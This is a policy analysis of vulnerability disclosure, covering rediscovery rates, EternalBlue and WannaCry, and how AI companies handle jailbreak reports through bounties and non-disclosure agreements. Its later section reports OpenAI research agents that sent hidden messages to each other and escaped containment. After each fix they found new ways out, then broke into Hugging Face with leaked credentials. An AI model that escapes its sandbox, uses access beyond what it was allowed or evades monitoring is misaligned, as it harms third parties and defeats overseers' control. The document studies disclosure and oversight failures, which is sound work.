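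The two teams also measured different periods. RAND's rate depends heavily on how long the owner keeps the collection before checking it, and rises to 40% over the full 14 years. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived before the fix became public, because after that almost nobody reports the flaw again. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. A project that takes longer to fix its flaws will appear to have more rediscovery because people have more time to report duplicates.

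RAND's other figures suggest that the gap is smaller than it looks. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public, but a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. If flaws became public at a constant rate, those lifetimes imply that roughly 13% to 17% did so each year, which is within the range that Herr and colleagues found. These percentages include more than rediscovery, since the finder of a flaw sometimes publishes it deliberately. But they are a reason not to treat 5.76% as the yearly chance that a secret will get out.

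Neither team could count attackers who found a flaw and kept it secret, and those cases matter most. Poor records also hide some duplicates. In 2014, two other groups independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other. It had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of the groups. Some of the duplicates that were counted, however, may not be independent discoveries, because researchers read each other's work and look in the same places.

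Herr and colleagues corrected their paper after first publishing it in July 2017. They had counted some duplicates created when Google's automatic testing system reported the same flaw twice, and removing such errors lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. They had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government could account for up to a third of the secretly exploited flaws detected each year. They dropped that estimate in October because no public research describes the flaws the government holds.

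Even the higher rates support telling the vendor privately instead of publishing at once. Second parties reported about 14% of the Android flaws within a month. If attackers found flaws at the same rate, and repairs took 50 days after private notice or 21 days after publication, the exposure model would give about 6 days of exploitation with private notice and 21 with publication.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

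The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Windows network file sharing and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years, and that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the NSA. The agency eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the stolen tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but its bulletin did not mention that someone had stolen a working tool for exploiting it. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

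On 12 May, WannaCry began to spread. It was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening a file, and it encrypted each machine's contents and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that acted as an off switch. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health trusts, according to the National Audit Office, and the health service cancelled thousands of appointments. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June a second, more expensive attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue.

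If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw several years earlier, most machines would probably have had the fix long before anyone stole the agency's tool. The agency's defenders can blame poor maintenance, because the patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. Most of the infected machines in the English health service ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, and their owners had not installed the patch. But the NSA knew that criminals might soon have a tool it had built, and the owners did not. A hospital with that information would have treated this update differently when deciding whether to interrupt its systems to install it.

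EternalBlue also shows that the argument over rediscovery leaves out theft. North Korea did not need to find the flaw, because someone had stolen the finished tool and published it. Herr and colleagues note that rediscovery accounts for only some of the ways government secrets reach other people. Of the five serious flaws they considered from the Shadow Brokers' leak, attackers had found and used only one before the leak. A holder deciding whether to keep a flaw secret should therefore add the chance of theft to the chance of rediscovery. The chance of theft may be larger, and it depends on the holder's own security, which the holder is likely to overrate.

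### The case for keeping some flaws

Governments use secret flaws to spy on other states, investigate criminals and test their own defences. They lose most of that use once the vendor issues a patch. RAND gives two reasons why disclosure might bring the public little in return. The flaws may be so hard to find that few others ever will, or software may contain so many that attackers would use another.

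The second reason is the weaker one. If attackers always have another flaw available, so does the government, which therefore loses less by disclosing one. BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once they had found a suitable flaw. The first reason supports keeping only the flaws that are hard to find, and RAND found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would stay secret. RAND also describes a stricter position, that a government should keep a flaw only if it is confident nobody else will find it.

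The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies jointly review a flaw and decide whether to tell the vendor. The White House published the rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. They favour disclosure in most cases and require the agencies to review any flaw they withhold every year. In slides on her research, RAND's Ablon lists the competing interests as defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries.

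Outsiders can't easily judge how well the process works because they know little about the number or type of flaws the government holds. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but that figure doesn't show how long the agency used them first. An agency that used a flaw for five years and reported it only after a theft could still count it as disclosed.

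### AI-assisted discovery in 2026

AI models have made software flaws much quicker to find. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* (2026). Partners with early access had signed agreements with confidentiality protections, but in May Anthropic confirmed that they could share their findings with other companies, governments and the public. Anthropic could become a bottleneck if every report had to pass through it.

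Open-source maintainers were already struggling with the number of reports. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models in a post to the oss-security mailing list. He was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a model, and to give up on embargoes. He also worried about leaks. AI companies train models on some of their users' conversations, so a maintainer who asks a chatbot to help write a patch might pass an embargoed flaw on to the chatbot's other users.

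In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) replied that training a new model takes much longer than an embargo. The lists allow an embargo of at most 14 days, and even the 90 days that a software project might get is probably too short for this to be the main worry. Dahlman also thought Stanley's assumption was too broad. A flaw found by running a small free model on a desktop computer is easy for others to find, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find may not be.

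Older evidence partly supports Stanley. In Herr and colleagues' study of Chrome, many duplicates occurred because Google's automatic testing system and an outside researcher found the same flaw, sometimes with similar tools. They argue that attackers are also more likely to have a tool that is widely available. Thousands of people asking the same model to search the same code should produce many duplicates. Maintainers could check this by recording which model found each flaw, what the search cost and how many others reported it.

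A short embargo can still help when flaws are easy to rediscover. Suppose attackers need a month on average to find a flaw, and the maintainers need 14 days to fix it. With an embargo, attackers would have an average of about 3 days to exploit the flaw before the fix. Without one, they could have the full 14. Dropping the embargo would help only if it made the repair faster, and Dahlman expects it to slow the repair, because public alarms interrupt people who are already overloaded. He adds that AI models have improved more at writing working code than at writing secure code, so reports will probably grow faster than the ability to deal with them.

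AI may do more harm after the embargo ends, by shortening the time users have to install a patch. Bilge and Dumitras found that, among the flaws that attackers went on to use against personal computers, 42% came under attack within 30 days of disclosure, so users often had a month or more to install a patch. The research firm Gartner said in 2026 that the time between a patch and an exploit had collapsed. ITPro's report of the briefing gives no figures, but the claim is consistent with Landolt and colleagues, who describe a fall to hours. At that speed, the health trusts that had not installed a patch after 59 days would have had almost no time to do so. An embargo can't help with this, because it ends when the patch comes out.

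### From software to AI models

Publicity probably speeds up repairs at AI companies too, since they also have to choose which problems to work on first, and customers and journalists can influence that choice. The 29-day estimate should not be applied to them, because Arora and colleagues measured the time until a vendor released a patch, and a company that trains its chatbot to refuse one version of a request may have to train it again when somebody rewords the request.

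The size of the surge in attacks after disclosure depends on how many people still run the flawed version. Once a company fixes a hosted chatbot, that number can be zero. An open-weight model is more like Windows in 2012, or worse, because its users lack the automatic patching that Windows users had. Even with that patching, Bilge and Dumitras were still seeing attacks for 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to the 18 flaws they studied when they finished their study, up to four years after disclosure.

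Their method may apply to AI systems better than their numbers do. A company that logs conversations can search them for a newly reported jailbreak to see whether anyone used it earlier, and for how long. That would give it real evidence of whether attackers already knew about the jailbreak, which researchers of ordinary software rarely have. Privacy rules and short storage periods limit how far back the company can look, and developers of open-weight models have no such logs for downloaded copies.

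Of the findings about software flaws, the rediscovery rates apply least well to AI systems. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in code that many skilled people were examining, and RAND studied a professional group's private collection. A jailbreak that an amateur found in an afternoon is probably much easier to rediscover than the flaws in either study, while one that took weeks of expensive automated search may be harder. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so people testing any of them could find it. A company that assumes a rate of 6% a year because RAND measured it for one group's software exploits could be wrong by a very large factor.

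The risk of theft is almost the same for AI companies. A company that has collected hundreds of working jailbreaks, some of which it has not yet fixed, holds something like the NSA's store of tools. It has to keep examples to train its defences. But if someone steals the collection, they won't have to discover the jailbreaks themselves, and the company's customers will need to know quickly which ones still work.

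## What happens when someone reports a flaw in a deployed AI model?

Researchers could measure how fast software companies fixed flaws because CERT/CC and others had kept dated reports for years. Many flaws in AI models never enter such a record. Someone who finds a flaw may not know where to report it, and a company that accepts the report may require them to keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argued that outside testers had no legal protection while looking for a flaw and no standard way to describe it afterwards. It also argued that nobody was responsible for passing the description to other companies whose models shared the flaw. Some of the paper's 34 authors worked at Google and Microsoft, and others at companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

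They first proposed a standard flaw report and rules of engagement for testers. Longpre and Appel say the report would include the system, the time, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. For a flaw in a model's answers, the tester would also state how often the bad answer appears, since a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. Second, they proposed that developers accept reports about safety as well as security and offer a safe harbor to testers who follow the rules. Third, they proposed a coordination center that would send each report to everyone affected.

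A position paper can't show how common these problems are, but two other studies have counted some of them.

### What companies will accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, drawn from product lists by the research firm Gartner. They checked each company's website and the bounty platforms, and ran web searches. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran bounties, and the rest took reports without paying or just gave a contact address. Among companies that build their own large models, only 8% had no reporting channel.

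Only 48 of the 264 mentioned AI flaws at all. The researchers counted how often these companies' policies named each type of flaw as eligible or ineligible:

| Type of flaw | Eligible | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
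| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they show fairly clearly that companies want to know when someone can steal customer data or copy their model, and are much less willing to accept a report that the model will explain how to make poison. Problems such as toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving these companies, yet only 5% of the companies treated such problems as reportable. The incident figures come largely from press coverage, which probably overrepresents failures that make good stories.

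Piao, Li and Woods sorted the companies into 46 that clarified how to report AI flaws, 115 that were silent and 103 that were restrictive. The restrictive group consists of the 96 with no channel and 7 that explicitly refused AI reports. The silent group is harder to interpret, because a company may accept a report that its policy doesn't cover, and the researcher can't know this before sending it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy, for example, but it had repaired one that let attackers run code through prompt injection. The legal risk is also hard to judge, because about two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI contained some kind of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others.

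These counts cover published policies as they stood in 2025. They don't include private programmes, and they can't show what a company does with a report.

### One report for many recipients

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems in more detail. Four belonged to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google), and the others to security coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies. They compared each system's scope, the questions on its form and what happened after someone submitted a report. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers use early versions of a new form to report real flaws they had found.

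Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations, but three of the four developer forms were for security vulnerabilities. The fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content, offered neither public disclosure nor coordination.

The forms also differed widely in what they asked for. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53 fields on its form, while OpenAI's security form had 7. Developers told the researchers that to repair a flaw, they needed to know the model's version and how the tester had reached it, for example through a website or another company's app. Most forms asked only for the model's name, so a report can reach the right company and still be of little use in repairing the flaw.

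Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies has to report it to each one separately, because recipients rarely pass reports on. Notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

FLARE-AI is meant to replace those forms with one. Suppose the researcher who found the chatbot's poison flaw uses it. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The last question protects the reporter, because possessing such material, even as evidence, may be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance about this. If the flaw does involve such material, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept it.

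The researcher then answers up to 30 questions, at least six of which are required. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it, based on which models are affected. The researcher can choose recipients from these suggestions, or download the report and send it personally. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default.

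A researcher can send the report to CERT/CC, which is part of the existing system for handling software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and look for the same weakness in products the researcher has never heard of. This could help the homework app from the earlier example, whose developer learned of the poison flaw only when the researcher published an account.

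Most of this is still a plan. FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it gave the researcher a file and a list of people to send it to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but doing so doesn't oblige them to repair anything. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or gets them dealt with faster.

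Wider distribution also brings back the risk of theft. A working universal jailbreak sent to 20 organisations can leak from any of them. Keeping no central copy helps, but the recipients still have theirs. It would be safer to send the full method only to developers and coordinators who need it, and a short description to everyone else.

### No channel, or a channel with a gag

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either had no disclosure programme or had one that excluded jailbreaks. Google relied instead on the reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and the other was a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had a place to explain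 how a jailbreak worked or guaranteed a reply.

Under its bounty programme, SpaceXAI asked people to report problems with its models to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper had sent the report of a universal jailbreak to that address and received only an automated reply. A single unanswered email can't establish how the company treats reports in general, but this one described an extremely serious flaw.

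Good connections with developers help people who report flaws only somewhat. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. Even so, Gleave finds that these developers dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetables for fixing it and don't promise to act.

The reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic require non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed, harmful biological information out of its models. Testers must apply. Those accepted may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones". OpenAI (2026) made its own biological bounty permanent in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. It also requires a non-disclosure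 agreement. The agreement for an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that a researcher who is turned down, or who won't sign, has nowhere to report a biological or chemical jailbreak safely. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its general security bounty, but its May 2026 policy gives an email address for reporting them. An address may not be enough, though, since SpaceXAI also had one.

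Anthropic treats jailbreaks for cyberattacks differently. In July 2026, it opened a programme for jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model, after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities.

| | Biological programme | Cyber programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the timing is coordinated |
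| Telling other developers | Only with consent | Allowed |
| Reward | Up to $35,000 | None |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, since Anthropic badly needed to show the government a credible process for cyber flaws. The timing fits, but there are other possible reasons. Testers in the biological programme receive a set of harmful questions that Anthropic has good reason to keep secret, and a recipe for a pathogen can't be patched. Those reasons justify hiding the questions, prompts and answers, but they don't explain why a tester needs permission to warn Google about a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed and that may still work on Google's models.

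The companies also decide for themselves how serious each jailbreak is. Anthropic grades submissions at its sole discretion using an internal rubric, and OpenAI doesn't show testers its grading criteria either. Since a confirmed jailbreak hurts a company's reputation, the company has a reason to rate it as less serious. The agreement forbids a tester who disagrees from showing the evidence to anyone else.

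### Changes since August

Some of the terms around disclosure have changed since Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote, but a tester bound by one of these agreements would gain little. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that OpenAI's bug bounty now pays more for exceptional critical findings, though a larger reward doesn't release testers from an agreement to stay silent. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common severity rating for cyber jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. A common rating could eventually make the grading less arbitrary.

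From 2027, Anthropic will give other organisations only 30 days before it discloses serious bugs it finds in their software, according to Zorz (2026) in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, because AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same bug. Anthropic sets no such deadline for security flaws that people report to it. Its May policy supports their right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission. If rediscovery is fast enough to justify a 30-day limit for other organisations, it is hard to see why Anthropic's own flaws should have no limit.

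### The developers' case

Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can type it into a chatbot straight away, whereas exploiting an ordinary software flaw usually takes some skill and may require days of work to build a tool. The evidence that a biological jailbreak works may also be dangerous, because the tester provides it by showing the harmful answer. A developer who pays testers and lets them publish whatever they like could end up funding a weapons manual.

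Independent testers accept much of this. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, puts universal jailbreaks in the same class as serious security vulnerabilities in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, and tells the developer about them before the public. It puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

Developers also argue that bounties and disclosure programmes suit flaws that someone can repair. In the policies that Piao, Li and Woods collected, Google described full mitigation of jailbreaks as possibly infeasible, and OpenAI wrote that problems with a model's security can't be "fixed directly". Meta excluded results that nobody could reproduce consistently. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, unlike a flaw that exposes somebody else's account. A programme that accepted all jailbreak reports would also probably receive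 thousands of trivial ones. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it launched in March, giving as examples those that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine.

The argument about the user's own session is weak, because the victim of a poisoning may never have used the chatbot. Inconsistent results are a nuisance, but a company can set a threshold. OpenAI's safety bounty already accepts prompt injections that work at least half the time. The flood of trivial reports is a good reason to publish clear standards for what counts as serious, something Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

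Their main answer is that the agreements cover too much. A company could keep harmful outputs and complete prompts secret, but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and tell governments and other affected developers immediately. This addresses the strongest objection, because attackers would learn little more than that a weakness had existed. Still, even a general description can help an attacker find a weakness, so some findings would need a longer delay.

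Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. If Google is right and a full repair takes years, the method should stay secret for longer, but it also becomes more important to warn everyone relying on the safeguard that it doesn't work.

Closed programmes can also encourage the publicity that developers are trying to avoid. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on X, where the developer sees them no sooner than anyone else, and Anthropic has warned that a researcher with no legitimate, well-paid channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market. It is unclear how many capable testers the agreements deter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's evidence is mostly complaints on the website Hacker News, including one from someone who was interested in the area but thought signing an agreement was "a lot to ask".

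### Why a company might not want a record

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the company didn't take reasonable care against a risk it could have foreseen. Suppose a criminal uses the poison flaw, and the victim's family sues the chatbot company. If an employee had read the researcher's report, graded the flaw as severe and left it in place for three months, the family's lawyers could show that record to a jury. If nobody had opened the email, they would have to argue that the company should have known about the flaw. A cautious company lawyer might therefore discourage employees from writing such assessments or inviting the reports in the first place.

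Staying silent about a reported flaw gives a company limited legal protection, because the researcher still has a copy of the report and the automated reply. A jury may also think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that tried to act on it. A log showing that engineers fixed the flaw in ten days would help the defence. Companies that expect to fix flaws slowly should therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid keeping records, and their records would be the most useful to the public.

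There is little direct evidence that companies leave reports unread because they fear liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash. The episode shows that OpenAI worries about liability, as any large company does, but not that anyone ignored a report for that reason. It is also unclear whether limiting liability would help. Companies might become more willing to write risks down, but they would also lose one reason to fix them.

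### The red-teaming report that NIST did not publish

Governments can also leave findings unpublished. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The targets were Meta's open-weight Llama model, a platform for building AI models, an avatar generator and a security product. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. Some got systems to reveal personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks.

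The participants wrote a report that NIST never published. One of them confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a blog post that mentions the date, January 2025, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. Donald Trump returned to office that month. In August 2025, WIRED revealed the story, citing several people familiar with the matter who said officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the new administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the explanation rests on unnamed sources.

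Company representatives attended the exercise, so they probably learned about at least some flaws in their own products. The report would have been more useful to people who weren't there. Anyone running a downloaded copy of Llama had to protect it without Meta's help, and other developers could have used the report to check whether their models had the same weaknesses.

The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance on generative AI risks, and participants reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. Organisations following the guidance could have acted on that criticism without learning how to attack any system. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI action plan called for revising the framework and for more testing of the same kind. A report on the earlier exercise would have been useful to officials doing that work.

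The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without the report, because it covers four very different products and some of the findings may have been trivial. NIST could have prevented misuse by removing only the working methods, while still publishing the number of flaws for each system, their severity and the problems with the guidance.

### How long do reported jailbreaks keep working?

There appears to be no public measurement of what happens after someone reports a flaw in a deployed AI model. Companies do release some figures about ordinary security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that neither the public nor policymakers can see how quickly developers respond to jailbreaks.

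In July, a researcher and collaborators from CERT described several ways past the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 December that the researcher says a jailbreak still works and the company doesn't answer emails. This is one person's account, but if it is right, the flaw has lasted for at least four months.

In the exposure model, if attackers need ten months on average to find a jailbreak, a repair after one month leaves them with about a day and a half of expected use, while a repair after four months leaves them with three weeks. Nobody outside the companies knows which repair time is closer to normal, or can therefore tell whether the non-disclosure agreements are reasonable. A short silence does the public very little harm if developers usually fix a reported jailbreak within a week, but if they usually take a year, the agreements conceal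 a danger that customers are still exposed to.

Researchers also can't compare repair times for AI models with and without publicity, as Arora and colleagues did for software. A regulator setting a deadline would have to guess how long a repair takes, and a school choosing between two homework helpers can't find out which developer deals with reports faster.

Measuring the time to a fix would be harder than it was for software, because a jailbreak that fails one day may work the next with different wording. A single repair date would hide that, so it would be better to measure how often the jailbreak and some close variants still succeed after one month, three months and a year. Anthropic already has most of what it needs to do this in its biological programme, which uses a fixed set of questions and a rubric for grading the answers. It could rerun every jailbreak it has paid for and publish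 the success rates without revealing the prompts.

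## What did late or partial information cost in the incidents of 2026?

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 left enough dated statements to work out who knew what, and when, although outsiders can't yet measure how quickly AI companies repair jailbreaks. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, but the people who restarted the tests in July did not know about them. In June, a US government order had led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it. In that case, the warning reached officials very quickly, and the dispute was over how much it mattered.

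### The Hugging Face timeline

In May and June, OpenAI was training and testing new research models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. It intended many of them to work alone and without internet access. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report and the summary it released the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

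| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' messages, and they let the test continue | On-call staff at OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI's incident responders |
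| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects an intruder but can't identify it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects it to Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish their reports | The public |

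OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring had failed, and a duty to disclose would not have helped because OpenAI had nothing to disclose yet.

Unlike the earlier signals, those in May and June were known to some staff. OpenAI wrote that the existence of the agents' message board and the significance of their communication "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of the July response. That wording leaves open whether the team in May had told anyone. The behaviour may have looked like ordinary cheating on a test, which AI developers see all the time. But the leaders were about to decide whether the tests could restart without information that colleagues had held for more than a month, and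 that counts as withholding even if nobody meant to hide anything.

### What an earlier warning could have changed

The best opportunity was probably on 5 July. Responders closed the weakness they had found, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Repairing one flaw at a time was not enough. The leaders needed to know that agents had been looking for ways out since May, had found some, and were passing them on to each other. That information would have given them a good reason to keep the tests off for longer than two days.

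A warning in late May might also have improved the behaviour of the research model that did most of the damage. Agents could exchange messages and reach the internet while OpenAI was training it, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar behaviour. If security staff had closed those routes in May, the model would have had less practice at using them, though nobody can say how much better it would have behaved.

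A warning could have helped Hugging Face too. OpenAI's investigators later found that agents had used Hugging Face accounts without permission on 13 and 26 May, with login credentials that users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July intrusion. But if Hugging Face had known about the activity in May, it could have searched for other exposed credentials before agents found 14 of them on 10 July. It isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI noticed the use of these accounts in May, so Hugging Face may have gone without a warning because OpenAI wasn't looking for such activity.

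OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that the name of one of its servers had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. If Hugging Face had already found the name and mentioned it on the 17th, OpenAI could have stopped the agents two days before they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face may not have recognised the name in time. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company sorted through more than 17,000 recorded events after hosted AI models had refused to help. The two companies found the match on 20 July, the day they compared credentials.

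OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about half an hour after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail, so the replay is a weak test of whether the system would catch something new. An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Faster alerts would not have been enough on 27 June, when staff received an alert, traced it to the agents and let the test continue.

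### Five weeks of partial accounts

OpenAI disclosed the incident a day after it made the connection. That was fast, especially since the law arguably did not require it to report the incident at all, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). But its first account gave few details. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the earlier signals. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies described the attack differently, and that OpenAI had not said what data the agents reached or how long they had access. Within days, AI executives were publicly demanding more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

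In July, Arnold and Llerena asked whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI staff partly answered this at a security conference on 5 August, when they revealed that the agents' activity had begun in May. The technical report three weeks later added that a team had noticed the activity at the time. Until then, the incident looked mainly like a surprising feat by a very capable model, which supported the case for stronger containment. The later facts also supported deciding who must be told about strange behaviour and who has the authority to stop a test. Anyone writing safety rules in early August was missing that part of the problem, although there is no sign that any particular rule was worse as a result.

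OpenAI could have issued a short statement before finishing its investigation, saying that some staff had seen earlier signs and that details would follow. It did have a fair reason to wait, since early accounts contain mistakes. For example, on 21 July it called its strongest model "pre-release", and a week later it had to explain that the model was a prototype it had never intended to release.

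The outside review is useful evidence about the agents' behaviour in July, but it does not settle who knew what, and the account of what staff saw in May and June still depends on OpenAI's word. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they could state whether it had removed anything important, and they reported no such removals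 beyond those noted in the text.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

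Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the night of Thursday 11 June about its own researchers' report of a way past Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the next day, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from both models, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

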